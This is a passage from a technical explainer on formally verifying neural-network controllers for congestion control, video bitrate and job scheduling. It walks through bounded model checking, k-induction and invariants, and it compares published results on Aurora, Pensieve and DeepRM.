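If the solver reaches the time limit without proving the requirement or finding a counterexample, the result is unknown and earns no points in the competition. Treating a timeout as a pass would be a serious mistake, because the gradient search usually finds easy counterexamples early but can miss others. Another of the competition's benchmarks contains counterexamples deliberately hidden where such searches tend to miss them.

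Timeouts are common on harder networks. Ladner and colleagues describe tests on six image classifiers in which alpha-beta-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 queries within the 1,000 seconds allowed for each. On the worst network, it failed to finish 14% of queries. An unfinished run can still be informative if the solver reports its bounds. In the toy example, one pass and a lucky trial at (−1, 0) would show that the maximum lies between 8 and 8.33.

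### Why networking controllers suit the method

The number of neurons gives a rough idea of how hard a query could be. Eliyahu and colleagues list 20 neurons for DeepRM, 48 for Aurora, 384 for Pensieve and, the most in their table, about 1,500 for a system that plans database queries. DeepRM's 20 neurons have about a million on/off patterns, few enough to try one by one. Aurora's 48 have about 280 trillion, and the number for Pensieve has 116 digits, so the solver must rule out most of their patterns without trying them. Aurora is still much smaller than the ACAS Xu networks.

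The number of inputs also matters, especially for solvers that split the input range into pieces. Halving every input once makes 32 pieces for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and about a billion for Aurora, which has 30. A solver rarely needs to split every input, though, and a narrow scenario may leave only a few free to vary. Most of these controllers have few inputs, but DeepRM's parameter count implies 4,460, most of them cells in its grid images. Splitting its 20 neurons is therefore more promising than splitting its inputs.

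Meaningful inputs also make requirements easier to write. An engineer can state "at least half the packets were lost" as a range of sending ratios, but has no comparable way to state "this picture contains a stop sign" in terms of pixel values. Checks of image networks therefore usually test whether small changes to one photograph alter its label. Eliyahu and colleagues saw meaningful inputs as an opportunity to check broader requirements on controllers than was usual for neural networks. The advantage shrinks when a requirement covers several decisions in a row, because the solver then needs a copy of the network for each step, and ten steps of Aurora amount to a network of 480 neurons.

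### What solvers could handle in 2021 and can handle now

In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues required the network to be feedforward, with no memory of earlier inputs, and its activation functions to consist of straight pieces, as ReLU does. The controller also had to choose its action without randomness. They therefore checked adapted variants of Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM rather than the original systems.

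Solvers have largely overcome the restriction on activation functions. Li and colleagues list tanh, sigmoid, softmax and the exponential function among the operations that alpha-beta-CROWN supports. The method needs only a line below and a line above each curve, and shrinking the input range brings the lines closer together. Curved functions are still harder than ReLU, because fixing a ReLU as on or off makes it exactly linear, while splitting the input range a finite number of times never does that for tanh. A solver can still prove a requirement that holds by some margin, but it may time out on one that barely holds. However, Zangooei and colleagues note that networking controllers often use ReLU.

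Some tools support networks with memory, but there is less evidence of how well that support works. The developers of alpha-beta-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV, three of the top five tools in 2026, say their tools accept recurrent networks, which carry information from one decision to the next. The competition's overview of its benchmarks lists no recurrent networks, so its scores are little evidence of how well the tools handle them. Checking such a network also requires a condition on its starting memory, and too wide a range may include memories that no real sequence of inputs would create.

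The format for writing queries has also improved. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, can describe a requirement that involves running the same network twice, for example to compare its actions on two similar inputs, which the competition's first standard language could not do. One of the competition's benchmarks, which covers neural networks for computer systems, includes five networks that choose video bitrates. The benchmark's designers simplified some of its networks to suit the solvers, so a solver that succeeds on the benchmark may not be able to handle a deployed system unchanged.

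Newer solvers also make mistakes. A SAT result is easy to confirm by running the network on the counterexample, but an UNSAT result depends on the solver being correct. Ladner and colleagues counted at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools in the main track, including one for alpha-beta-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. They hope eventually to require every UNSAT result to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

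Rounding adds another risk, because most solvers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while a computer runs the network with limited precision. For Aurora, a tiny rounding error could turn a small cut in the sending rate into a small increase. Requiring the output to be below −0.001 instead of below 0 would leave a margin for such errors.

The solver may check a deterministic version of a controller that acts randomly when it runs. Many controllers sample from their action probabilities during training. Zangooei and colleagues check the version that always takes the most likely action, which they say is common practice in deployment. This is reasonable where operators do run the controller that way. But if Pensieve sampled its bitrate, it could still choose the highest one despite a proof that the highest is never the most likely choice. With six bitrates, the highest could be the second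 most likely and still have a probability of almost one half.

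## How are decisions that follow one another checked?

A robot that alternates between turning left and turning right forever never reaches its target, even if neither turn is a mistake by itself. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) used formal checks to look for such loops, among other faults, in 780 trained networks that had each succeeded in at least 96% of their training runs. Tests on a physical robot confirmed that the flagged networks were flawed.

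A query about a single decision cannot find a loop. One needless cut to Aurora's sending rate does little harm, so it matters more whether the cuts continue. After each cut, Aurora takes new measurements, which become part of the input to its next decision. Checking each decision separately ignores this link and can also miss harm that builds up gradually. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that a controller can withstand small disturbances at every step and still reach an unsafe state over a long run.

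### States and transitions

Kazak and colleagues took their solution from model checking, which describes a system as a set of states and searches for forbidden paths through them. Eliyahu and colleagues developed the approach further in a tool named whiRL. A state x is one complete input to the neural network, such as Aurora's 30 numbers. Since the network always gives the same output for the same input, the state also determines the action. The user then writes conditions on these states:

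| Condition | Meaning | Example from Aurora | Example from Pensieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(x) | A run can start in x | True of every state | Only one chunk has arrived, at the default bitrate |
| T(x, x′) | x′ can come directly after x | x′ drops the oldest interval in x and adds a new one | The histories move on by one chunk, and one chunk fewer remains |
| B(x) | x is bad | Heavy loss, and Aurora does not slow down | Recent high-definition chunks arrived quickly, and Pensieve picks a low bitrate |
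| G(x) | x is good | Any state except an idle link on which Aurora does not speed up | Any state except fast downloads with the lowest bitrate chosen |

Aurora's runs can start in any state because a route or the competing traffic may change at any moment. T usually allows many next states for the same x, since the environment can respond to one action in different ways. Under G, any state outside the scenario counts as good, so a run breaks the idle-link requirement only if the link stays idle and Aurora never speeds up.

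### Safety over k steps

A safety requirement forbids bad states. To check it over several decisions, the solver looks for states x₁ to xₖ that satisfy

I(x₁) and T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) and (B(x₁) or … or B(xₖ))

Bounded model checking searches for a run of at most k states that starts in a permitted state, in which each state can follow the one before and at least one is bad. It covers every run up to that length but none longer. For Aurora, k = 1 is enough to decide a safety requirement because any state can be a starting state. A single bad state is therefore a violation, and if no bad state exists, no run of any length can reach one.

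The length of a run matters when runs start in particular states. Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate this kind of query with the toy network from the previous section, keeping both inputs between −1 and 1. After a positive output y, each input can rise by at most ½. After an output of 0 or less, each can fall by at most ½. They ask whether y can reach 10 within three steps. It can't in any number of steps, because y is at most 8 for all inputs in this range.

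A better test is whether y can drop to −10 in a run that starts at (0, 0). A single query over the square returns SAT, since y is −18 at (1, 1), but it doesn't establish whether the run can get there. With k = 3 the result is UNSAT, because y stays above −9.8 in the first three states of every run. With k = 4 it is SAT:

| State | Inputs | Output y | Allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (0, 0) | 1 | Inputs can rise |
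| x₂ | (0, 0.5) | −6 | Inputs can fall |
| x₃ | (−0.5, 0.4) | 1.5 | Inputs can rise |
| x₄ | (0, 0.9) | −10.8 | Bad state reached |

The third state makes the violation possible because the first input falls by ½ while the second barely changes. This brings the output back above 0 and lets both inputs rise again. Someone who stopped checking at k = 3 would have seen no sign of the violation.

### Joining copies of the network

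A verification query can contain only one network, so whiRL checks a run of k states by placing k copies of the network side by side and treating them as one larger network. For the run above, four copies give 8 inputs, 16 neurons and 4 outputs. The input condition P requires the first pair of inputs to be (0, 0) and each later pair to follow from the previous pair and the previous output. P must therefore refer to outputs as well as inputs, which whiRL's solver, Marabou, allows. The output condition Q requires at least one of the four outputs to be −10 or less.

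The computation needed rises steeply as copies of the network are added. With k copies of a network of n neurons, the largest possible number of on/off patterns grows from 2ⁿ to 2^(kn). For the toy network, four copies raise it from 16 to 65,536. For Aurora, a second copy squares a number already in the trillions. These are worst cases, but the measured times also grew quickly. When Eliyahu and colleagues checked whether Aurora must eventually slow down on an overloaded link, the queries took seconds up to k = 3, minutes from 4 to 6 and hours for 7 and 8. At k = 9, the solver had not returned a result after 24 hours.

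Kazak and colleagues recommend starting with a small k and raising it as time permits. In their tests, paths of two states were often enough to reveal a violation. They also suggest using solvers that reuse work from smaller values of k, though they knew of none for neural networks in 2019.

### Liveness and cycles

A liveness requirement says that something good eventually happens. No finite stretch of bad luck violates it, because the good state might come next. A violation has to go on forever, and the way to show that with finitely many states is to find a cycle:

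I(x₁) and T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) and not G(x₁) and … and not G(xₖ) and (xₖ = x₁ or … or xₖ = xₖ₋₁)

The last part requires the run to return to a state it has already visited. The network then repeats its earlier action and the environment can respond as before, so the run can loop forever without reaching a good state.

Aurora's sliding window makes these cycles easy to describe. Write v₁ for the three measurements from the oldest interval, v₂ for those from the next, and so on. Then consecutive states are

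- x₁ = (v₁, v₂, …, v₁₀)
- x₂ = (v₂, v₃, …, v₁₁)
- x₃ = (v₃, v₄, …, v₁₂)

Consecutive states share nine of their ten intervals, so five copies of Aurora have only 14 distinct intervals, or 42 numbers, that can vary. Without the overlap, they would have 150 separate inputs.

A cycle leaves even less freedom. If the run returns to its start after two steps, x₃ equals x₁, so v₃ = v₁, v₄ = v₂, v₅ = v₃ and so on. The history must alternate between two sets of measurements, x, y, x, y and so on, and the next state must be y, x, y, x and so on. The solver has to choose only six numbers. A cycle of length 3 repeats x, y, z in the same way. (In the formula above, the repeated state appears twice, so a cycle of length 2 needs k = 3. Eliyahu and colleagues appear to use k for the length of the cycle itself when they report their results.)

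Aurora's inputs do not include the sending rate, so its state can repeat even when the rate does not. On an idle link, Aurora can cut the rate at each step while delay stays at its minimum and every packet arrives. The measurements then repeat in a cycle as the rate falls towards its minimum.

The search for cycles can miss violations however large k is. Aurora's inputs are real numbers, so a run can stay in the scenario forever without exactly repeating a state. For example, the latency ratio might rise from 1.001 to 1.0011 to 1.00111. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that bounded model checking cannot detect such violations. An UNSAT result for every k tried would therefore not prove that the liveness requirement holds.

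### Why Pensieve needs a deadline

Pensieve's input includes the number of video chunks left to download, which falls by one at every step, so no state can occur twice in the same video. The liveness query, which searches for a cycle, would therefore return UNSAT for any network, including one that always picks the worst bitrate.

The video also ends, so "eventually" has no useful meaning beyond the last chunk. Eliyahu and colleagues instead use bounded liveness, which replaces the cycle with a deadline:

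I(x₁) and T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) and not G(xₗ) and … and not G(xₖ)

The controller gets the first l − 1 steps to adjust. A run is a violation if none of its states from step l to step k is good. For Pensieve, a violation could be a short video in which every download is fast but Pensieve always requests the lowest bitrate. The checks covered k from 2 to 8, or videos of 12 to 36 seconds. The largest query joined eight copies of the network, with 3,072 neurons in total, and took about an hour.

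Despite its name, bounded liveness is closer to safety than to liveness, because a finite run is enough to show a violation. *SMT-based Model Checking of Transition Systems* (Bourke, 2023) uses the example of a heater, where "the temperature eventually exceeds 10" is a liveness requirement, but replacing "eventually" with "within five minutes" makes it a safety requirement. One could turn Pensieve's deadline into an ordinary bad state by adding a step counter to the state and treating it as bad once too many steps have passed without reaching a good state.

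### When the model allows too much

T is the hardest part to write because nobody can list exactly which measurements may follow an action on the Internet. When an exact T would be too complicated, Eliyahu and colleagues use an over-approximation, which must accept every transition that can happen but may also accept some that cannot.

The conditions that Eliyahu and colleagues list for Pensieve's transitions cover the download histories, the remaining chunks, and the last bitrate and chunk size, but not the buffer level. Suppose the player has 8 seconds of video stored and downloads a four-second chunk in 1 second. It then has 8 − 1 + 4 = 11 seconds stored, but those conditions alone would also allow 4 seconds or 20.

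If the solver proves a requirement with such a T, the proof also holds for the real player, because it covers the run with 11 seconds. A counterexample may be spurious, for example if it relies on the buffer dropping from 8 seconds to 4 after a fast download. The user then has to add the missing rule to T and try again. Every counterexample is guaranteed to be genuine only if T matches the real system exactly.

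A chunk's size equals its download time multiplied by its throughput, and most solvers for neural networks cannot handle a product of two unknowns. Eliyahu and colleagues avoided the product by fixing one of the dependent quantities. This leaves out cases with other values, so a proof covers only the fixed values, but a counterexample is no less realistic.

### Proofs for runs of any length

Bounded model checking can refute a requirement, but in general it can't prove one for longer runs. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the tool to do this. Their version, whiRL 2.0, adds k-induction, an older method for checking hardware. For a safety requirement it involves two queries, and both must return UNSAT:

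- **Base case:** a run from a permitted start that has a bad state among its first k states.
- **Inductive step:** k states in a row that are not bad, followed by one that is. These states can begin anywhere, including places that no real run reaches.

The base case and the inductive step together rule out every violation. Suppose some run did reach a bad state, and consider the first one. The base case shows that it comes after the first k states, so the k states directly before it are not bad. The inductive step shows that a bad state cannot follow k states in a row that are not bad.

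In *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck describe a small circuit that stores three bits. At each tick, every bit moves one place to the right, and the last bit returns to the front. The circuit starts at 100 and goes through 010 and 001 back to 100. Suppose 110 must never occur. That state belongs to a separate loop, from 110 through 011 and 101 back to 110, which the circuit never enters from its start.

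The base case holds for any k, since 100, 010 and 001 are all acceptable. The inductive step depends on k:

1. With k = 1, it fails. The state 101 is not bad, and 110 follows it.
2. With k = 2, it fails again, because 011 and 101 are both acceptable and lead to 110.
3. With k = 3, it succeeds. The only state that leads to 011 is 110, which is bad, so three acceptable states in a row never lead to 110.

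The requirement therefore holds forever, although the solver never looked at more than four states at a time.

The failures at k = 1 and k = 2 were not violations, because the circuit never reaches 011 or 101. The usual response to a failed inductive step is to raise k, but this does not always help. If the circuit could also stay in 101 for a tick, it could stay there for any number of steps before moving to 110, and the inductive step would fail for every k. Sheeran and colleagues solve this by requiring all the states in the sequence to differ. In a finite system, such a sequence must end, so the method always reaches an answer. With Aurora's real-valued inputs, a sequence of different states can go on without end, so that guarantee no longer applies.

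For liveness, Amir, Schapira and Katz use a single query:

T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) and not G(x₁) and … and not G(xₖ)

This query doesn't require a cycle, and it has no condition I, so the sequence can begin in any state. An UNSAT result means that any k consecutive states in a run include at least one good state. This also covers runs that never repeat a state, which the search for cycles misses, because an endless run without a good state would contain k consecutive states that aren't good.

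The query tests a stronger property than the liveness requirement because it sets a deadline of k steps. A controller that always recovers, but takes longer from worse starting states, could satisfy the requirement and still fail the query for every k. A SAT result is therefore inconclusive, even for Aurora, where every state is a permitted start, because the next state after the sequence might be a good one.

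whiRL 2.0 alternates between the two methods. At each k it first searches for a counterexample and then attempts an inductive proof. If neither succeeds, it raises k by one and continues until it reaches a time limit. On the overloaded-link requirement, Amir, Schapira and Katz obtained a proof for runs of any length at k = 5, in about four and a half hours. Bounded model checking would need no end of larger queries to cover the same runs.

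### Invariants

An invariant can make a long inductive proof unnecessary. It is a condition φ on states that meets two requirements:

- every permitted start satisfies φ
- if x satisfies φ and x′ can follow x, then x′ satisfies φ

Every state in every run then satisfies φ. If no bad state satisfies φ, the system is safe. In the circuit, "exactly one bit is 1" is an invariant. It holds at 100, and moving the bits doesn't change how many are 1. Since 110 has two 1s, the circuit never reaches it. This proof requires checking only a single step, while k-induction without the invariant needed k = 3.

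The difficulty is finding φ. Amir, Schapira and Katz note that no algorithm can find a useful invariant in every case. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary programs, where k-induction often fails on complicated loops until someone supplies a strong enough invariant.

The definition doesn't help show that Aurora is safe. Every state is a permitted start, so φ must be true of every state and cannot exclude the bad ones. Amir, Schapira and Katz use "invariants" for weaker results about Aurora, which limit the network's output over a given range of inputs. These limits hold for each decision within the range, but they don't show that a run's inputs stay in that range.

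whiRL 2.0 finds such limits by binary search. Suppose a check has shown that Aurora can slow down on an idle link, and the user wants to know by how much. The tool asks the solver whether an output of −0.5 or lower is possible. If it is not, the tool tries −0.25, and if it is, −0.75. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so seven queries are enough to locate the limit between −1 and 0 to within 0.01. This works because an UNSAT result at −0.5 also rules out every lower output. A limit of −0.5 would mean that no single decision in this scenario cuts the rate by more than about 1.2%. The requirement would still be false, but an engineer would know how badly one decision can break it.

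whiRL 2.0 can also ignore inputs that the user considers irrelevant, such as Aurora's five oldest intervals. The solver then has to prove the requirement for every value those inputs could take. This is another over-approximation, so a proof carries over to the full network, while a counterexample may be spurious. In that case the tool returns to the original query. A successful proof also tells the user that the ignored measurements make no difference to the requirement.

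More recent work combines induction with functions learned from data. A barrier certificate is a function that separates the starting states from the bad ones, and in the usual form its value must not rise as the system runs. Neural networks can learn such functions, which a solver then checks. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) lets the value rise temporarily within k steps, which makes suitable functions easier to find.

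Checks over many steps still take a lot of computation. Marzari and colleagues class most current solvers, including Marabou and alpha-beta-CROWN, as tools for single decisions, and they report that modelling the environment over long runs severely limits the size of the systems people can check. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, used k-induction to verify that a simulated spacecraft eventually docks with another. To make this feasible, they cut each hidden layer from 256 neurons to 20, replaced tanh with ReLU and reduced the maximum starting distance from 150 metres to 5. They also had equations that approximate the spacecraft's motion, whereas a congestion controller shares its link with traffic that is much harder to predict.

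## What did checks of fixed scenarios find in Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM?

In 2019, Kazak and colleagues wrote seven requirements for Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM, covering situations where the right action would be obvious to an engineer, such as a fast connection with a full video buffer, or a cluster with no free processors. Their tool, Verily, found violations of five. Two years later, Eliyahu and colleagues used whiRL to check ten requirements on the same controllers and found violations of six. Their results conflict with Verily's on some points, and later work on whiRL 2.0 contradicts one of whiRL's main results. The findings therefore depend on the exact wording of each requirement and on which trained network is checked.

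### Can Custard get stuck at a low rate?

For congestion control, Kazak and colleagues studied Custard, the first version of Aurora. When a Custard sender is alone on a link and uses only a small part of its capacity, every packet arrives and the delay stays constant. If Custard keeps its sending rate the same, the next measurements will match the previous ones, so it will make the same decision again and never use the rest of the link.

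The query looked for a single state with this effect in which all entries in the history were equal, loss was 0, and the sending rate matched the rate of acknowledgements. The other limits were wide. Rates could reach 10⁹ megabits per second, far more than any real link carries, and latency could reach 100 milliseconds. Custard also takes its own past rewards as inputs. Kazak and colleagues calculated these from the rates and the latency, because a solver that set them independently might have returned a state whose rewards did not fit its measurements.

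The solver ran for about a minute on a laptop and found no such state. It also found no counterexample to a second version of the query, which let the two rates differ slightly.

Both results cover only an unchanged rate. A network that lowered its rate in all these states would also pass, although it would use even less of the link. Custard's inputs include the sending rate, so a falling rate changes the state at every step. A search for a state that repeats immediately therefore cannot find a falling rate. Eliyahu and colleagues later pointed out that all the 2019 checks used paths and cycles of the minimum length, which made them ordinary queries about a single decision.

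### Aurora on idle and overloaded links

Eliyahu and colleagues retrained Aurora with ReLU neurons in place of tanh and checked that version, whose rewards were similar to the original's.

The two scenarios are an idle link and an overloaded link. In both, latency stays close to its minimum, with all ten latency gradients in the history between −0.01 and 0.01 and all ten latency ratios between 1 and 1.01. On the idle link, every sending ratio is 1, so no packets are missing. On the overloaded link, every sending ratio is at least 2, which indicates heavy loss. Heavy loss with low latency is typical of a link with a shallow buffer, which has little room to queue packets and so drops them instead of delaying them.

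| Scenario | Requirement | Outputs that violate it | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle link | The rate eventually changes | 0 at every step | No violation up to k = 10 | Seconds |
| Idle link | The rate eventually rises | 0 or less at every step | Violation at k = 2 | Seconds |
| Overloaded link | The next decision lowers the rate | 0 or more | Violation at k = 1 | Seconds |
| Overloaded link | The rate eventually falls | 0 or more at every step | No violation up to k = 8, unknown for 9 and 10 | Seconds to hours |

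In the idle-link violation, Aurora keeps lowering its sending rate until it reaches the minimum, and then stays there. The measurements do not change on the way down because they do not include the rate itself. Suppose the link can carry 1,000 packets per second and Aurora sends 400. All 400 arrive, so the sending ratio is 1. No queue forms, so latency stays at its minimum and the latency ratio is also 1. After 28 outputs of −1, Aurora sends about 200 packets per second, and after about 93 it sends 40, but both ratios are still 1. Aurora's neural network receives the same 30 numbers at 40 packets per second as at 400, so it gives the same output.

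The ratios help Aurora work on links of very different speeds, but they also make its inputs identical for a nearly full link and a nearly empty one when neither has a queue. This does no harm if Aurora speeds up whenever there is no congestion. If it slows down instead, its inputs stay the same, so it has no signal to correct the mistake.

The requirement that the rate eventually changes is weak. A constant output of 0.0001 would meet it, even though the rate would take about 277,000 intervals to double. The result is more useful when combined with the idle-link violation. A history that never changes is the simplest kind of cycle, so the check rules out an output of exactly 0 for every constant idle-link history. The network's output is continuous, so it cannot change sign without crossing 0. The retrained Aurora must therefore either speed up on all of these histories or slow down on all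 of them.

If it always speeds up, the endless cuts happen only if measurements fluctuate within the 1% range. If it always slows down, they happen even on a perfectly steady idle link. Eliyahu and colleagues do not say which case their counterexample was, although the second would be a much more serious fault.

On the overloaded link, the solver found a history for which Aurora's output is exactly 0, so the sender keeps its rate while losing at least half of its packets. The loss in this history fluctuates from one interval to the next. An output of 0 is the mildest possible violation. The solver returns any counterexample it finds, not necessarily the worst one, so this result does not show whether Aurora can also speed up under heavy loss.

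Eliyahu and colleagues call the limits in their scenarios somewhat arbitrary. A controller that passes with latency ratios up to 1.01 might fail at 1.02, and the delay on a real idle link could easily vary by more than 1%. They suggest trying several limits, or searching for the widest range in which a requirement still holds.

### What whiRL 2.0 proved about Aurora

*Towards Scalable Verification of RL-Driven Systems* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021), the longer version of the whiRL 2.0 paper, addressed both the timeouts and the arbitrary limits. For the overloaded link, it replaced the bound of eight steps with a proof by induction at k = 5. The proof shows that in any five consecutive decisions under heavy loss and low latency, at least one lowers the rate.

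The proof rules out a sender that never slows down, but it does not establish that the rate falls overall. Four outputs of 1 followed by a tiny cut would satisfy the requirement and still raise the rate by about 10% every five decisions. Nothing suggests that Aurora follows this pattern, but ruling it out would take a stronger requirement, such as that the rate is lower after five decisions than before them.

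The induction query took hours, while the search for cycles at k = 5 took only minutes on a different computer with a single thread. One likely reason is that the solver must choose 42 numbers for five consecutive states but only 15 for a cycle of length 5.

Amir and colleagues also looked for the heavy-loss conditions in which Aurora can fail to slow down at the next decision. The user sets an upper limit on the sending ratio, and a binary search raises the lower limit until the solver finds no more violations, which takes seconds. They ran this search on several Aurora networks they had trained on the same data to about the same average reward, and the networks failed in different ways.

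In some of the networks, a violation required a history whose highest sending ratio was at least twice its lowest. Such a network might keep its rate when loss swings between 50% (a ratio of 2) and 75% (a ratio of 4), yet slow down when loss is steady at 90%. This fits the fluctuating loss in Eliyahu and colleagues' counterexample. In other networks, only the size of the ratios mattered. The network always slowed down as long as every ratio stayed below some value M, and could fail once the range extended slightly above it. (Amir and colleagues write this range as starting at 1. Taken literally, that includes a loss-free link, where slowing down would be a mistake.)

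In their conference slides, Amir and colleagues call this a search for the "2nd best" behaviour. Their similar search for the largest single cut on an idle link also took seconds, but they do not give the resulting limit in the paper.

### Two opposite results for the idle link

Amir and colleagues report a proof that Aurora eventually speeds up on an idle link, a requirement they say they used as Eliyahu and colleagues had formulated it. They say that induction succeeded at k = 2 within a few seconds and that the proof covers runs of any length. They make the same claim in the published conference version.

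This cannot be true of the network in which Eliyahu and colleagues found their counterexample. Both papers give k = 2, but for opposite results. An induction proof at k = 2 means that, on an idle link, at least one of any two consecutive decisions raises the rate. The counterexample is a cycle in which no decision raises the rate, so it violates this condition.

The simplest explanation for the conflict is that the networks were different. Amir and colleagues describe theirs as having a single hidden layer of 48 neurons, while the original Aurora has layers of 32 and 16, which also add up to 48. Retraining alone could also have changed the result, as could an error in one of the encodings. Amir and colleagues do not discuss the conflict. They write that the first version of whiRL could not verify the requirement, and they cite the earlier paper as finding that Aurora can lower its rate at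 the next decision. In that paper, Eliyahu and colleagues had reported a worse failure, in which Aurora keeps cutting its rate until it reaches the minimum.

The counterexample is probably more reliable than the proof, because it is easier to confirm. But a counterexample in one trained network is not evidence against a proof about another, so it is fair to conclude that at least one retrained Aurora could cut its rate to the minimum on an idle link, and that another may not have had this fault.

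### Pensieve on very fast and very slow links

For Pensieve, Kazak and colleagues used the network that its designers had released. They wrote two requirements:

- **Fast link:** Only one chunk of video is left, the buffer is quite full, and all recent chunks were at the highest bitrate and arrived in less than the four seconds they take to play. Pensieve should choose the highest bitrate.
- **Slow link:** The buffer holds less than four seconds, and all recent chunks were at the lowest bitrate but took more than four seconds to arrive. Pensieve should choose the lowest bitrate.

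There is little doubt about the right action in either case. A four-second chunk encoded at 4,300 kilobits per second can arrive in under four seconds only if the link carries more than that, so the fast link can sustain the highest bitrate. The slow link carries less than 300 kilobits per second, which is too little even for the lowest bitrate.

The solver could not multiply download times by throughputs, so Kazak and colleagues fixed the download times in each query and let the throughputs vary within a realistic range for those times. They ran 160 queries for each requirement, which took about 100 minutes at an average of 40 seconds per query.

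Both requirements failed. On the fast link, Pensieve chose the lowest bitrate, the worst of the six options, in 55 of the counterexamples. A query returns at most one counterexample, so this happened for at least a third of the 160 download histories. That share depends on how Kazak and colleagues picked the histories, and it does not measure how many viewers would be affected.

These mistakes were serious by the designers' own measure. Under Pensieve's simplest reward, dropping from the highest bitrate to the lowest loses 4 points for quality and another 4 for the sudden change. The buffer was well filled and there were no later chunks to download, so there was little risk of freezing to justify the drop.

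Kazak and colleagues do not say which bitrates Pensieve chose on the slow link. Choosing even the second-lowest bitrate would count as a violation, so these failures may have been milder.

### Whole videos at the lowest quality

Kazak and colleagues noted that a requirement could also give Pensieve several steps to adjust. Eliyahu and colleagues checked requirements of this kind, using bounded liveness over short videos. They trained their own Pensieve network following the designers' instructions and had it always pick the bitrate with the highest score.

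Pensieve violated the fast-link requirement if it chose the lowest bitrate every time during a video, even though the buffer held at least four seconds of video and each past chunk had taken less than four seconds to download. The solver found a violation for every k from 2 to 8. In the longest, a 36-second video, Pensieve requested all eight chunks after the first at the lowest bitrate.

This definition of a fast link is looser than the one from 2019. A chunk at the lowest bitrate, 300 kilobits per second, downloads in 3.9 seconds on a link that carries about 308 kilobits per second. That link counts as fast because the download takes less than four seconds, but the lowest bitrate may well be the right choice for it. Whether a counterexample is a real mistake depends on its download times. Eliyahu and colleagues say the inputs in theirs indicated that Pensieve could and should have chosen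 a higher quality, but they do not print the times.

In the slow-link scenario, the buffer held exactly one chunk and past downloads had taken more than four seconds. A violation was a video in which Pensieve never chose the lowest bitrate. The solver found no violations for any k from 2 to 8.

### Why the slow-link results differ

Kazak and colleagues found slow-link violations in Pensieve, but Eliyahu and colleagues did not. They checked different networks, which alone could explain the difference. But the results would be compatible even for the same network, because the requirements cover different situations.

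Kazak and colleagues started from a full history of slow downloads, all at the lowest bitrate. This history never occurs in Eliyahu and colleagues' runs, which begin after one chunk at the default bitrate, the second-lowest, with zeros in the rest of the history. The history holds eight chunks, so that first chunk is still in it at the eighth decision, where the longest check ends.

The word "eventually" also makes the 2021 requirement much easier to meet. One wrong choice was a violation in the 2019 check, but in the 2021 check a video violated the requirement only if Pensieve never made the right choice from the deadline's starting step onwards. With no grace period, a controller could pass by choosing the lowest bitrate for one chunk and too high a bitrate for the other seven, although a viewer on such a slow link would see the video freeze repeatedly.

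Amir and colleagues then used whiRL 2.0 to prove a slow-link requirement in about 20 minutes, under assumptions they call realistic. The appendix to their longer version shows that the proof is narrow. It covers only cases where all eight past downloads took the same time, between 4 and 15 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds (111 possible histories), and the last chunk had the second-lowest bitrate. They proved that the highest bitrate is never Pensieve's first choice under these conditions. The second-highest could still be its first choice, which would also freeze the video on such a link.

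This proof is therefore consistent with the 2019 violations, in which Pensieve may have chosen any bitrate above the lowest. It rules out the worst error on links with steady, slow downloads, but it does not cover a link on which one chunk takes five seconds and the next takes nine.

### Does the penalty for freezing explain Pensieve's mistakes?

Eliyahu and colleagues conjecture that Pensieve passed the slow-link check and failed the fast-link check because its reward penalizes freezing heavily. They suggest a stronger incentive to use available bandwidth might improve the fast-link result.

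The conjecture fits the paper's own results well. The videos start with very little in the buffer, so a high bitrate risks freezing playback until several chunks have downloaded quickly. A Pensieve network that has learned to choose low bitrates at this stage might keep choosing them for too long, and eight chunks is a short time. Repeating the checks during training showed the same pattern.

A heavy penalty for freezing explains the 2019 results poorly. In Kazak and colleagues' fast-link scenario, the buffer was quite full and only one chunk remained, so the penalty should have done little to push the network toward the lowest bitrate. In their slow-link violations, Pensieve made the opposite error, choosing too high a bitrate when the buffer was almost empty. A heavy penalty for freezing should have made that error rare.

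A lack of suitable training data could explain more of these failures, since Mao and colleagues filtered out recordings of very fast and very slow links, and the final chunk of a video is only one of many decisions in each episode. None of these studies varied only the reward or only the training data, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

### DeepRM with free and full clusters

The checks of DeepRM used a cluster with 10 units of processing and 10 units of memory. A small job needs one unit of each for one time step, while a large job needs the whole cluster for 20 steps. Kazak and colleagues wrote four requirements, each about a single decision, and Eliyahu and colleagues later reused them.

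| Cluster | Waiting jobs | Right action | Verily (2019) | whiRL (2021) | whiRL 2.0 (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half used | Five small | Start one | Failed | Unclear | Holds |
| Empty | One large | Start it | Held | Unclear | Not covered |
| Full | Five small | Wait | Failed | Failed | Always fails |
| Full | Five large | Wait | Failed | Failed | Always fails |

The queries took only seconds in all three studies. Kazak and colleagues attribute this to the scenario, which fixes the jobs and the backlog so that only the part of the input describing resource use can vary.

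The most harmful of the 2019 failures is DeepRM's on the half-used cluster. Five small jobs are waiting, and each needs a tenth of the cluster for one step. All five would fit in the free half, but DeepRM starts none of them. Holding back a long job can be useful, but holding back these jobs has no such benefit because they are as short as a job can be and there is room for all of them.

On a full cluster, DeepRM chose a job that could not start. The simulator treats this the same as waiting, so training did not reward the network for waiting instead. The failure would matter in a real scheduler that acted on the choice without checking it first.

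### A contradiction in the 2021 results for DeepRM

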